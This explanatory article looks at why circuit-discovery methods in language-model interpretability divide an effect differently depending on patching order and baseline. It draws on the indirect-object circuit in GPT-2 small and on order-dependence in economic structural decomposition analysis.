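# Why circuit discovery methods divide the same effect differently, and which circuit claims survive it

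## What a circuit claim says and how it is tested

A language model predicts the next word of a text using millions or billions of learned numbers, with no record of what any of them is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out. Much of its work is looking for circuits, which are subsets of a model's components, and the connections between them, that produce a given behaviour. A component is any part of the model that an experimenter can alter separately, such as an attention head, an MLP layer, a single neuron, or a learned feature (a pattern of internal activity that stands for some concept). A circuit claim names the components and often estimates how much each one contributes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists detecting hidden intentions and confirming that a model lacks some capability among the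 tasks for which researchers most need this kind of evidence, so it matters whether the estimates measure what they appear to measure.

### The transformer as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer holds several attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms each position's vector separately.

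The usual picture of a stack suggests that each layer hands its result to the next. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the same computation in a way that suits the search for circuits better. Each position has a running vector, the residual stream. A head or MLP takes in the stream, computes something from it, and adds the result back. At any depth, therefore:

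residual stream = token embedding + outputs of all earlier attention heads + outputs of all earlier MLPs

After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The higher the logit, the more probable the token.

GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by present standards, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP. Ignoring constant terms, its final stream at any position is the sum of 157 vectors: one embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs. The model is thus a graph whose nodes are its components. An edge runs from each component to every later one, because the later one's input is a sum that includes the earlier one's output. A path is a chain of edges from an input or component to the output.

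Each component adds its output to the stream without removing what was already there, so the information it read also reaches later layers by a route around the component. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) call this route the component's bypass and point out that an attention head's bypass also includes the other heads in the same layer. Changing one head's output leaves its bypass unchanged, so later layers work on a mixture of altered and unaltered information.

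The mixture causes a problem because the later layers are nonlinear, so the effect of changing one head can depend on what the bypass carries. Each MLP applies a nonlinear function to its input, and a step called layer normalisation rescales the stream before each layer by an amount that depends on everything in it.

Attention heads add another source of interaction because a head's output multiplies an attention pattern by a set of values, and both depend on the stream. The pattern determines how much the head draws from each token. To compute it, the head compares a "query" vector at the current position with a "key" vector at each position up to and including that one, then converts the matches into weights that sum to one. The head uses these weights to average the "value" vectors from those positions. Earlier heads can change where a later head draws from, through its queries and keys,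 or what it moves, through its values. If an experimenter records the pattern and holds it fixed, the head becomes linear in the values, a simplification that attribution graphs use.

### A task with a known answer

The standard test case is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, chose this task for GPT-2 small because it has a simple solution: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the remaining one. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

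Their main measure was the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, and GPT-2 small gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of them. A logit difference of 3.56 on a single sentence means that the model rates Mary about 35 times as probable as John.

Logits are a better measure here than probabilities because the logit difference isolates the choice between Mary and John. A component that raises every name's logit equally cancels out. The difference is also close to additive, so a component that adds a fixed amount to Mary's logit raises the difference by that amount, whatever its starting value. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note that two extra points of logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting level. They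 also warn that when a model strongly favours the wrong answer, an intervention that merely damages the model will push that answer down and so improve the logit difference. Looking at the two logits separately as well helps to catch this.

### Patching

An activation is the vector that a component produces on a particular prompt, and patching replaces one activation with another. The clean prompt shows the behaviour, as the sentence about Mary and John does. The corrupted prompt is an altered version, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". The experimenter runs the model on the corrupted prompt and stores its activations, then runs it on the clean prompt but overwrites one head's output with the stored value. All later layers recompute from there, and the effect of the patch is the resulting fall in the logit difference between Mary and John. The experimenter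 can also patch a clean activation into the corrupted run, and the two directions can give very different numbers.

Patching can only reveal components whose output differs between the two prompts. Suppose the corrupted prompt reads "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". It still repeats a name, so a head that detects only that some name has occurred twice will produce the same output on both prompts, and patching it will change nothing. A corrupted prompt with three unrelated names has no repetition, so patching can reveal such a head. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends corrupted prompts that resemble ordinary inputs, since these keep the model's behaviour consistent. It also favours the logit difference, partly because this metric can expose components that work against the right answer.

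The substituted value is called the baseline, and it doesn't have to come from a single corrupted prompt. Some researchers use zero, an arbitrary value that later layers may never receive when the model runs normally. When Wang and colleagues removed heads, they replaced each head's output with its average over many three-name sentences, which removes the information about who is who but keeps the grammar.

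### The heads that find Mary

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first looked for heads that change the logit difference directly, then for heads that feed those, and so on. They used path patching, a variant of activation patching in which the substituted activation reaches only chosen later components. They found 26 heads in seven groups.

| Group | Where it attends in the example | What its output does |
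|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | From each token to the one before | Copy information about the first "John" onto "went" |
| Duplicate-token heads | From the second "John" to the first | Signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction heads | From the second "John" to "went" | Give the same signal, using what the previous-token heads left there |
| S-inhibition heads | From the last token to the second "John" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" (the S is for "subject") |
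| Name mover heads | From the last token to "Mary" | Copy the name they attend to into the output |
| Backup name mover heads | From the last token to one or both names | Take over the copying if the name movers are removed |
| Negative name mover heads | From the last token to "Mary" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |

Three of the heads are name movers, eight are backups, four are S-inhibition heads and two are negative name movers. The other nine belong to the three groups that detect the repetition. The evidence is strongest for the name movers. On average, they place 59% of their attention on the right name. When the researchers passed a name straight through one of them, that name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. The researchers skipped some checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads for lack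 of time. They can only guess at the purpose of the negative name movers, which may hedge against confident mistakes.

The account also led to a correct prediction. If GPT-2 small relies on detecting a repeated name, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. Adding a sentence about Mary raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, whereas with an added sentence about John the rate was 0.4%. Vaidvanathan and colleagues describe the circuit as the nearest thing to ground truth in a realistic language model and the most common benchmark for methods that locate behaviour.

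### Mattering, sufficing and contributing a share

Researchers who report a circuit tend to claim several things at once. They may claim that a component matters, that a set of components suffices, or that a component contributes a stated share of the effect. Barez and colleagues propose a separate score for each kind of claim.

Researchers test whether a component matters by removing it and measuring the fraction of performance lost, called the necessity score. A large loss is good evidence that the model was using the component on those prompts, but a small loss is weak evidence that it was not. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads compensated. A large loss also doesn't show that the component is specific to the behaviour being tested. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits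 for six tasks in five models. At the level of heads and MLP blocks, the circuits shared most of their components, and removing another task's circuit hurt accuracy about as much as removing the task's own.

To test whether a set of components suffices, researchers remove everything else and measure faithfulness, the amount of the full model's behaviour that remains. The 26 heads kept 87% of the logit difference, 3.10 out of 3.56. That figure depends on what counts as "everything else". Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs running, and found that the model could not do the task when they removed all the MLPs after the first layer, so what suffices is the 26 heads plus the MLPs. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), a study of subject-verb agreement, avoided faithfulness on the grounds that the rest of the model is too hard to delimit, especially when the candidate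 is a single component. It measured necessity and a differently defined sufficiency instead.

A high score also does not rule out other circuits. A smaller set of heads, without the backup and negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference. This was closer than the 26 heads came, partly because leaving out components that push against the right answer inflates the score. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that a component can be sufficient without being necessary, if another component can do the same job alone, or necessary without being sufficient, if the job needs both.

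The claim about shares is the most demanding because it needs a decomposition, a division of the total effect into contributions that add up exactly to it. Patching results don't directly give these contributions, because a head's measured effect can depend on which run is patched. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured head 9 in layer 9, a name mover, on 1,000 pairs of prompts. Putting its corrupted activation into the clean run lowered the logit difference by 0.294, which ranks it twelfth among the 144 heads. Putting its clean activation into the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, which ranks it first. Better data would not remove this disagreement. Barez and colleagues propose scoring attributions by their agreement with the measured effect of an intervention, but this does not settle which figure to use, since their formula uses the clean run and so treats 0.294 as correct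 by definition.

The share of the effect assigned to the whole circuit also depends on the order in which heads are replaced. In the same experiments, replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68. Replacing only the circuit's 26 heads lowered it by more, 4.75, and replacing only the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. If the circuit is replaced first, it accounts for 4.75, or 129% of the total, and the other heads account for about minus 1.08. If the other heads are replaced first, they account for 1.44 and the circuit accounts for the remaining 2.24, or 61%. Both divisions add up to 3.68, apart from rounding, and nothing in the model gives a reason to prefer one order. This raises the question of which statements about the circuit remain true when several exact methods give different shares.

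Economists divide changes in output, trade and welfare among their causes in the same way. Dietzenbacher and Hoekstra, for example, divided a change in Dutch output among shifts in exports and changes in technology. Harrison, Horridge and Pearson ask in *Decomposing Simulation Results with Respect to Exogenous Shocks* how much of North America's welfare change from a multilateral trade liberalisation is due to Japan's part in it.

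## Why dividing an effect among its causes depends on the order: what economists found

The question about Japan has the same form as the question about GPT-2's attention heads. Some economic cases are simple enough to work out by hand, and they show why the answers differ.

### Two factors, two exact answers

Suppose that y is the product of x₁ and x₂, as the area of a field is the product of its width and its length. If x₁ grows by Δx₁ and x₂ by Δx₂, then y grows by

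Δy = Δx₁·x₂ + x₁·Δx₂ + Δx₁·Δx₂

where x₁ and x₂ stand for the starting values. The first term is the growth that would occur if only x₁ changed, and the second is the growth that would occur if only x₂ changed. The last is the interaction term. In the field it is the new corner, which exists only because the field became both wider and longer.

A decomposition into two contributions has to put that corner somewhere. As de Boer (2006), in *Structural decomposition analysis and index number theory*, shows, there are two ways to do this by changing one factor at a time:

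x₁ changes first: Δy = [Δx₁·x₂] + [(x₁ + Δx₁)·Δx₂]

x₂ changes first: Δy = [Δx₁·(x₂ + Δx₂)] + [x₁·Δx₂]

In each line, the first bracket is the contribution of x₁ and the second is that of x₂. Both lines add up exactly to Δy. They differ only in how they assign the interaction term, which goes entirely to whichever factor changes last.

Harrison and colleagues give an example in which x₁ rises from 1 to 2 and x₂ from 1 to 3, so their product rises from 1 to 6. If x₁ changes first, it contributes 1 and x₂ contributes 4. If x₂ changes first, x₁ contributes 3 and x₂ contributes 2. Switching the order changes each contribution by 2, which equals the interaction term, the product of the two increases (1 × 2).

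The same arithmetic explains why the indirect-object circuit's share depended on the order. The interaction term between its 26 heads and the other 118 is 3.68 − 4.75 − 1.44, or −2.51. The term is negative because the two groups' effects overlap, so each group contributes 2.51 less when it comes second than when it comes first.

The order doesn't matter when the causes don't interact. If y were x₁ + x₂, or any sum in which each factor has its own term, each factor would contribute the same amount whether it changed first or last. For a smooth function F of many causes, the order doesn't matter if the cross-derivative ∂²F/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ is zero for every pair, which means that changing one cause never alters the effect of another. Products don't meet this condition, and neither do transformers, because they multiply values by attention patterns and have nonlinear MLPs.

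### More causes, more orders

With three causes there are six orders in which to change them, and with n causes there are n! (n × (n−1) × … × 1). A cause's contribution depends on which other causes have already changed, but not on the order in which they changed, so many of these orders give it the same contribution. Each of the other n−1 causes has either changed or not, so one cause can have up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ different contributions. Muradov (2021), in *Structural decomposition analysis with disaggregate factors within the Leontief inverse*, counts 16 per cause when there are five causes and 512 when there are ten. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the number is above 10⁴³.

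Economists knew that their decompositions were not unique, but many treated this as a technicality. Dietzenbacher and Los measured how much it mattered in *Structural decomposition techniques* (1998). They used input-output tables, which record how much each sector of an economy buys from every other, for the Netherlands in 1986 and 1992. For each of 214 sectors they divided the change in labour costs among four causes:

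- labour cost per unit of the sector's output
- technical change, meaning changes in the inputs that sectors need from one another
- the mix of products that final buyers want
- the level of final demand, from households, government, investors and foreign customers

The model multiplies these four causes together, using a matrix called the Leontief inverse to account for indirect purchases. Four causes can be ordered in 24 ways, and Dietzenbacher and Los computed the results for all of them. De Boer reproduces the results for ten sectors. In one of these, computer services, labour costs rose by 1,597 million guilders, from 1,245 million to 2,842 million.

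| Cause of the change in computer services | Smallest of 24 | Largest of 24 | Average of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour cost per unit | 119 | 248 | 180 |
| Technical change | 584 | 823 | 700 |
| Mix of final demand | 209 | 302 | 253 |
| Level of final demand | 333 | 599 | 463 |

Depending on the order, technical change accounts for 37% to 52% of the growth, and the level of final demand for 21% to 38%. The two ranges overlap slightly, so which cause is larger may also depend on the order. All 24 decompositions use the same data and each add up to exactly 1,597, so the differences between them are not measurement error.

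The range tends to be wider where the changes are larger. Labour costs in computer services grew by 128%, and the gap between the largest and smallest figures for the level of demand is 57% of their average. In special primary education, where costs grew by 32%, the gap is 21%. Interaction terms are products of changes, so they shrink faster than the changes do. Replacing every head's output with its value on a different prompt is a large change, which is a reason to expect wide ranges in circuit work too.

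Some conclusions hold in every order. In each of the ten sectors de Boer lists, every cause keeps the same sign in all 24 decompositions. We can therefore say that technical change raised labour costs in computer services, but the claim that it accounted for 44% of the rise depends on the choice of decomposition.

### Choosing a single answer

Most users of these studies want one number per cause, and economists have several ways to produce it. A common one is to divide the effect using one order and then its reverse, such as 1234 and 4321, and average the two results. Economists call these two results the polar decompositions. *Structural decomposition techniques* reports that their average came remarkably close to the average over all 24 possible orders of four causes.

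Part of the appeal is a property called time reversal, which requires each contribution to keep its size and change its sign when an analyst swaps the start and end dates. A single order fails this test. In the field example, x₁ contributes +1 if it changes first on the way up, but −3 if it changes first on the way down. Averaging an order with its reverse gives +2 and −2. The two measurements of head 9 in layer 9, 0.294 and 2.575, fail the test in the same way.

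The polar average is still somewhat arbitrary because it depends on how the causes are numbered, and any cause could come first. With four causes there are 12 pairs of mirror-image orders, and the average of each pair passes the time-reversal test. Muradov repeats the statistician de Haan's objection that there is no reason to prefer one pair. Averaging over all the orders removes the need to choose a pair, and game theorists call the result the Shapley value.

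Another approach is to change each cause separately while holding the others at the midpoint between their starting and final values. For two factors, this gives the average of the two exact answers. For three, it leaves a residual of one quarter of the term Δx₁·Δx₂·Δx₃. The residual was tiny in the Dutch data, but Dietzenbacher and Los still warned that the midpoint form "only conceals the problem". A small residual shows that the contributions nearly add up to the right total, but the contributions in each of the 24 exact decompositions add up exactly, and those decompositions still disagree with one another.

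De Boer prefers a formula by Montgomery, which comes from the theory of price indexes. It uses the logarithmic mean of two positive numbers:

L(a, b) = (a − b) / ln(a/b)

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. The change in y therefore divides exactly into one piece per factor:

contribution of xᵢ = L(final y, starting y) × ln(final xᵢ / starting xᵢ)

For the field, L(6, 1) is about 2.79, so x₁ contributes 1.93 and x₂ contributes 3.07. The calculation doesn't use an order, and it satisfies time reversal. When the quantity is a sum of many products, as labour costs are, the analyst applies the formula to each product and adds the results.

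De Boer tried the Montgomery form on the Dutch data and mostly found figures close to the 24-order average. For technical change in computer services, the formula gave 731 or 676, depending on how he treated trade margins, transport margins and value-added tax, against an average of 700. Wholesale trade was an exception. Technical change there ranged from 388 to 614 across the 24 orders, while the Montgomery form gave 625 under one treatment and 244 under the other, so how he prepared the data made more difference than the order did. The formula also requires positive numbers. De Boer could replace zeros with very small values, but he had to redistribute changes in stocks, which can be negative in some years.

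Current studies still rely on shortcuts because averaging over all orders becomes too computationally demanding. Muradov tested four shortcuts on Danish and Dutch tables with five to eight causes inside the Leontief inverse. The one that came closest to the full average, which Muradov treats as the true result, averages just two contributions for each cause, when it comes first and when it comes last. The test supports this shortcut as an approximation to the full average, but it can't show that the full average is the right answer.

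Economists have recently paid more attention to errors in the data. At a 2026 conference in Seville, Lioussis and Yamano presented *Decomposing Export-Related Emissions in Global Production Networks*, which divides changes in the greenhouse gas emissions embodied in exports between 2002 and 2022 among emission intensities, input structures and export volumes. They also assessed how errors in the input-output coefficients affect the results. Such an assessment is useful, but different orders would give different results even with perfect data. Jensen, in *Sense and sensitivity of structural decomposition analysis*, reports from experience at Statistics Denmark that choices made before the calculation can alter the outcome and probably even the conclusions. One such choice is whether to value goods at fixed-year prices, at previous-year prices or in chained values.

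### Who gains from free trade

In the Dutch sectors the order changed the size of each contribution. In the trade example from Harrison and colleagues it also changes a sign. They used GTAP, a model of the world economy in which prices and production in every region adjust to a change in policy. The exercise removes barriers to imports in three packages:

1. barriers between nine regions of the Asia-Pacific group APEC
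2. APEC's barriers to imports from the rest of the world
3. the rest of the world's barriers to imports from APEC

Together the three packages lower North American welfare by 2,252 million dollars. The contributions, in millions of dollars, are as follows.

| Method | Package 1 | Package 2 | Package 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1, 2, 3 | −6,611 | −10,108 | 14,467 |
| Order 1, 3, 2 | −6,611 | −13,577 | 17,936 |
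| Order 2, 1, 3 | −2,725 | −13,994 | 14,467 |
| Order 2, 3, 1 | 2,762 | −13,994 | 8,980 |
| Order 3, 1, 2 | −1,809 | −13,577 | 13,134 |
| Order 3, 2, 1 | 2,762 | −18,148 | 13,134 |
| Average of the six | −2,039 | −13,900 | 13,686 |
| Straight line | −973 | −14,887 | 13,608 |

Every row adds up to −2,252, apart from rounding. Free trade within APEC (package 1) costs North America 6,611 million dollars if it comes first but gains it 2,762 million if it comes last. The interaction terms account for the reversal. Having package 2 in place improves the effect of package 1 by 3,886, and having package 3 in place improves it by 4,802. A further 685 appears only when all three are present. Adding these to −6,611 gives 2,762.

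One way to avoid choosing an order is to apply each package separately to the original economy. The three effects are then −6,611, −13,994 and 13,134, which add up to −7,471, more than three times the actual loss. Muradov's preferred shortcut, which averages each package's effect when applied first and when applied last, comes much closer. It gives −1,925, −13,786 and 13,801, which are close to the six-order averages but add up to −1,910, about 340 off the actual total.

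Harrison and colleagues propose a different calculation, the last row of the table. They divide every policy change into, say, 100 equal instalments and apply one instalment of everything at a time. Within an instalment the changes are so small that their interaction is negligible, so the effect divides cleanly among the causes. The analyst recalculates the effects after each instalment and adds up each cause's contributions over all 100. As the steps become smaller, the contribution of cause i approaches an integral:

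contribution of xᵢ = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂xᵢ)·(dxᵢ/dt) dt

Here t runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. This is straight-line attribution, which machine-learning researchers call integrated gradients. In the field example, x₁ = 1 + t and x₂ = 1 + 2t, so the contribution of x₁ is the integral of 1 + 2t, which is 2. The other factor contributes 3.

Economists use the term path dependence when the contributions assigned to causes depend on the route their values take from start to finish. A path here is a route through values, not a chain of connections in a circuit. The possible values of three causes fill a box, with the starting values at one corner and the final values at the opposite corner. Changing the causes one at a time follows the edges of the box, and the six possible orders are the six shortest edge routes. Changing them together follows the diagonal. All routes give the same total effect,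 but they can divide it differently among the causes.

The straight line is one of infinitely many routes. If x₂ instead follows 1 + 2t², starting slowly and then speeding up, x₁ contributes 1.67 and x₂ contributes 3.33. The Montgomery form corresponds to the route on which each factor grows at a constant percentage rate. Harrison and colleagues regard the straight line as natural because each cause changes at a constant absolute rate. They concede that the best route probably depends on the model, and that the contributions add up exactly on any route. A constant absolute rate does not seem more natural than a constant percentage rate for an economy, where people often think about growth in percentages.

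Harrison and colleagues also prove that the straight line agrees with the average over all orders when the model is quadratic, containing only squares of causes and products of two causes. In such a model, the effect of changing x₁ depends linearly on every other cause xⱼ. Because xⱼ changes before x₁ in half of the orders and after it in the other half, its average value when x₁ changes is the midpoint between its starting and final values. Along the straight line, xⱼ moves steadily from start to finish while x₁ changes, so its average value is again the midpoint, and the two methods give x₁ the same contribution.

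Averaging over orders and following a straight line can give different results when the model is not quadratic. Take F = x₁²·x₂, with both causes rising from 0 to 1. Neither cause has any effect alone, so averaging the two orders gives each a half. The straight line gives x₁ two thirds and x₂ one third, because F responds more strongly to x₁ along the way. Both methods are exact and treat the causes symmetrically, but in the trade model they give −2,039 and −973 for package 1.

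Ten regions can be ordered in more than 3 million ways, too many to compute, but the straight line let Harrison and colleagues answer the question about Japan. Japan's removal of its import barriers contributed a gain of 12,995 million dollars to North America, while North America's removal of its own contributed a loss of 34,542 million, about 15 times the total change. Percentages are of little use when large contributions of opposite sign nearly cancel, which can also happen in a circuit with negative name movers.

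### Causes that cannot vary separately

Every method so far assumes that the analyst can change one cause while holding the others fixed. In some economic models this is impossible. One example involves value added, the part of a sector's revenue left for wages and profits after paying for inputs. In a closed economy, each guilder of output consists of payments for inputs and value added, so the two shares must sum to one. A standard decomposition nevertheless calculates what would have happened if value added per guilder had changed while inputs per guilder stayed fixed. Dietzenbacher and Los, in *Structural Decomposition Analyses with Dependent Determinants*, call this situation nonsensical.

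They address this by redefining the causes. When a sector's value added per unit changes, they scale all its inputs by the same factor so that the shares still sum to one. They count any remaining change in the mix of inputs as a separate cause, and leave the definition of final demand unchanged.

They compared the two approaches on Dutch data for 33 industries between 1972 and 1986. Under the standard method, changes in value added per unit contributed −19.9% of the growth in total value added, and changes in inputs contributed 16.6%. With the redefined causes, the contributions were −2.0% and −1.2%. Final demand accounted for about 103% under both methods. The standard figure for value added per unit ranged from −24.0% to −15.9% depending on the order, so no single order or average of orders could have produced −2.0%.

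They also adapted the data to create a case with a known answer. If all imports compete with domestic products, total value added must equal total final demand net of imports, so final demand explains 100% of the growth and the other causes explain none. The redefined causes gave this result, but the standard method attributed −19.9% of the growth to value added per unit and 19.8% to inputs. These two large contributions nearly cancel, and they don't correspond to any change that could have happened.

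The remedy requires judgement, because choosing the causes well takes some knowledge of how they move together. Scaling all inputs in proportion is a reasonable default, but if an analyst knows that new machines replaced one particular input, only that input should shrink.

More recent work has found a similar problem in estimates of uncertainty. Jin and Kondo (2026), in *Dependence of Direct Carbon Intensities on Input Coefficients in the Uncertainty Quantification*, studied carbon footprints with a Japanese input-output table of 509 sectors. A sector's direct emissions depend on its fuel purchases, which are also among its inputs. They ran 10,000 simulations with random errors in the table, first treating emissions and inputs as independent and then linking them. Linking them barely changed the average emission intensities but raised their relative uncertainty by more than 10% in 96 sectors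 and by 5% to 10% in another 118.

A transformer has constraints of this kind too. The weights in an attention pattern sum to one, for example, so one weight can rise only if another falls. Unlike an economist studying past data, an experimenter can override such constraints, and the network will still produce an output. The measured effect is real, but it may come from a combination of activations that never occurs when the model runs normally.

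### When even the total depends on the route

In the examples so far, the total has been the same for every order because the quantity of interest was a function of the causes, with one value at the start and one at the end. Some economic quantities are not functions of this kind. CoPS, the Australian research centre behind the modelling software GEMPACK, gives an example where Japan removes tariffs with the European Union and with North America. The value of Japan's GDP rises by 5.06% in either order, but an index of the quantity of GDP rises by 1.149% in one order and 1.130% in the other. The software builds up that index from small changes, and the index has no underlying level that determines its final value.

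The best-known case is consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would be willing to pay for a good and what they actually pay. When one price rises, the loss of surplus is the area to the left of the demand curve between the old and new prices. When two prices rise, an analyst can add one such area for each good. But the first price rise shifts the demand curve for the other good, so the second area depends on which price rose first.

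If the demand curves are straight lines, the totals from the two orders differ by

(∂x₁/∂p₂ − ∂x₂/∂p₁) · Δp₁ · Δp₂

where x₁ and x₂ are now the quantities that people buy and p₁ and p₂ are their prices. The total is therefore the same in both orders when the two cross-derivatives are equal, meaning that the price of good 2 affects demand for good 1 exactly as the price of good 1 affects demand for good 2. The same condition, applied to every pair of prices, makes the total independent of the route in general.

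Ordinary demand curves usually violate it. A price rise leaves buyers poorer, and poorer buyers cut back more on some goods than on others. *Measuring Hicksian Welfare Changes From Marshallian Demand Functions* (Dumagan and Mount, 1991) states, following work by Silberberg from 1972, that consumer surplus has a unique value only if demand for all the goods whose prices change responds to income in the same proportion.

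One response is to fix the route by a rule. *The Three Consumer's Surpluses* (Dixit and Weller, 1977) describes a proposal of this kind by Willig and examines how well the resulting surplus approximates better-behaved measures. Another response is to assume preferences for which the result doesn't depend on the route. *On the path independence conditions for discrete-continuous demand* (Batley and Ibáñez, 2013) works through several such cases, including one in which a change in income affects demand for only one good. These assumptions are convenient, but the consumers in the data may not satisfy them.

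The more satisfying solution was to measure something else. Let E(p, U) be the least amount of money that a person needs at prices p to reach a level of well-being U. If U stays fixed while prices change, the cost to the person is

E(new prices, U) − E(old prices, U)

This expression contains only the starting and final prices, so it is the same for every route between them. The corresponding demand curves, which describe what people would buy if someone compensated them for each price change, are derivatives of E. Their cross-derivatives are second derivatives of the same function, so they are equal.

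Nobody can observe these compensated demand curves directly, because real buyers don't receive the compensation. Dumagan and Mount recover them from ordinary demand with a standard result called the Slutsky equation:

compensated ∂xᵢ/∂pⱼ = observed ∂xᵢ/∂pⱼ + xⱼ · ∂xᵢ/∂(income)

The last term cancels the loss of purchasing power. They use this to approximate the cost of several simultaneous price changes, and the approximation was very accurate in their numerical examples.

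Under the new measure, the total doesn't depend on the route because the cross-derivatives are equal, but the contribution of each price does unless the cross-derivatives are zero. Dividing the cost between higher petrol prices and higher bread prices therefore still requires choosing an order.

An analyst also has to choose U. The compensating variation sets U at people's original level of well-being and is the payment that would make up for the change at the new prices. The equivalent variation sets U at the level they reach after the change and is the payment that would affect them as much as the change does, but at the old prices, so the two amounts generally differ.

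## Running path patching: how the baseline and the direction change the answer

When patching one head's output in a transformer, an experimenter must choose whether the rest of the model runs on the clean or the corrupted prompt. An economist makes the same choice when deciding which cause to change first. The experimenter must also choose a replacement value for the head's output and decide which later components can change in response.

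### The procedure

Wang and colleagues invented path patching to separate two ways in which a head can matter. Head 9 in layer 9, or L9H9 for short, copies a name into the output, but it can also change what the heads in layers 10 and 11 do. Ordinary activation patching measures both effects together. In path patching, the experimenter picks a sender, the head whose output will change, and one or more receivers, the only places where the change may arrive. A receiver can be the final residual stream, or the queries, keys or values of later heads. The measurement takes four runs:

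1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and store its activations.
3. Run it on the clean prompt again, with the sender's output set to its corrupted value and every other head frozen at its clean value. Let the MLPs and layer normalisation recompute, and store what arrives at the receiver.
4. Run it on the clean prompt once more, insert the stored value at the receiver, let everything after that recompute, and read the logit difference.

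The path's effect is how far the logit difference falls from its value in the ordinary clean run. Wang and colleagues averaged this fall over more than 200 pairs of prompts, using their ABC corruption, which replaces the original names with three unrelated ones.

Freezing the other heads in step 3 isolates the path by preventing the change from reaching the receiver through another head. But the MLPs do recompute, so a "direct" path in this sense may still run through several of them. An experimenter who also froze the MLPs would measure a different effect.

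Wang and colleagues started with the final residual stream as the receiver and found the three name movers, L9H9, L9H6 and L10H0. They then made the name movers' queries the receiver and found the four S-inhibition heads. Using the S-inhibition heads' values as the receiver, they found duplicate-token and induction heads, and using the induction heads' keys, they found the previous-token heads.

The choice of what to freeze can change the size and even the sign of a patching effect. Patching the direct path from L9H9 or L9H6 to the output caused a large drop in the logit difference. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced each head's whole output and let all later heads recompute, the logit difference fell by only 0.294 for L9H9 and rose by 0.473 for L9H6. Both experiments patched activations from three-name prompts into a clean run. The results probably differ because later heads compensate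 when they can recompute.

### From one path to any set of paths

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths from input to output. Their device is to give each path its own copy of the input. A network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the stream, has four paths:

output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

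In an ordinary run, x₀ to x₃ are all the same input. To test the claim that only some paths matter, the experimenter feeds the clean prompt into the copies that belong to those paths and the corrupted prompt into the others. If the claim is right, the output should hardly change. The score is

proportion explained = 1 − (average change from corrupting the other paths) / (average change from corrupting all paths)

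They tried this on induction, where a model continues a repeated phrase the way it went before, in a small model with two attention layers and no MLPs. The textbook account, in which one previous-token head feeds two induction heads, explained only 28.2% of the induction heads' effect. This rose to 73.5% after they added paths for heads that attend to their own position, for matches several tokens long, and for one head's tendency to repeat any earlier word.

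Even a perfect score would show only that the chosen paths are enough to produce the behaviour. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a behaviour that depends on a majority vote among identical components. Any majority of these components would score 100%, although the model uses all of them.

Patching a single edge also changes every path through that edge. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) presents a method called IPE (Isolating Path Effects) that alters one complete path from the input embedding to the logits. IPE can't test every path in turn because there are too many. In each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, a path can pass through one of the 12 heads or none, and then through the MLP or not, which gives 26¹² paths, or about 10¹⁷.

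### How automated versions work

Running the procedure by hand is slow, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) note in *AtP* that the compute needed to test every component grows in proportion to the number of components. Barez and colleagues compare several ways researchers have automated the search.

ACDC, the algorithm from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), follows the manual procedure most closely. It starts at the output and replaces the activation on each incoming edge with its corrupted value. If the metric changes by less than a threshold, it deletes the edge. Otherwise it keeps the edge and moves on to the edges that feed it. Deleted edges stay corrupted during later tests, so those tests run on a partly corrupted model. Barez and colleagues list sensitivity to the pruning order and the threshold among ACDC's limitations.

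Edge attribution patching, or EAP, replaces the separate tests with an estimate from calculus:

effect of an edge ≈ gradient of the metric × (clean activation − corrupted activation)

Two forward runs and one backward run give the estimate for every edge at once. But the gradient describes the model's response to a very small change, and patching makes a large one. Kramár and colleagues found two ways this type of approximation can fail, both of which can make an important component look unimportant. The variant EAP-IG averages gradients at several points between the corrupted and clean values, and another variant, PEAP, also distinguishes token positions. Other methods use gradient descent to learn which edges or components the model can do without. These tend to find smaller circuits, but their results depend on training settings such as the learning rate.

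Path patching can also be automated. Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, used a version that keeps a head if its effect exceeds the average by a set number of standard deviations, then makes that head a receiver and repeats the search in earlier layers. They first discarded heads that scored low on two quick tests, one of which measures how much a head's activations differ between the clean and corrupted prompts. This removed 56% of the heads on average and cut the search's computation by 60% to 93%.

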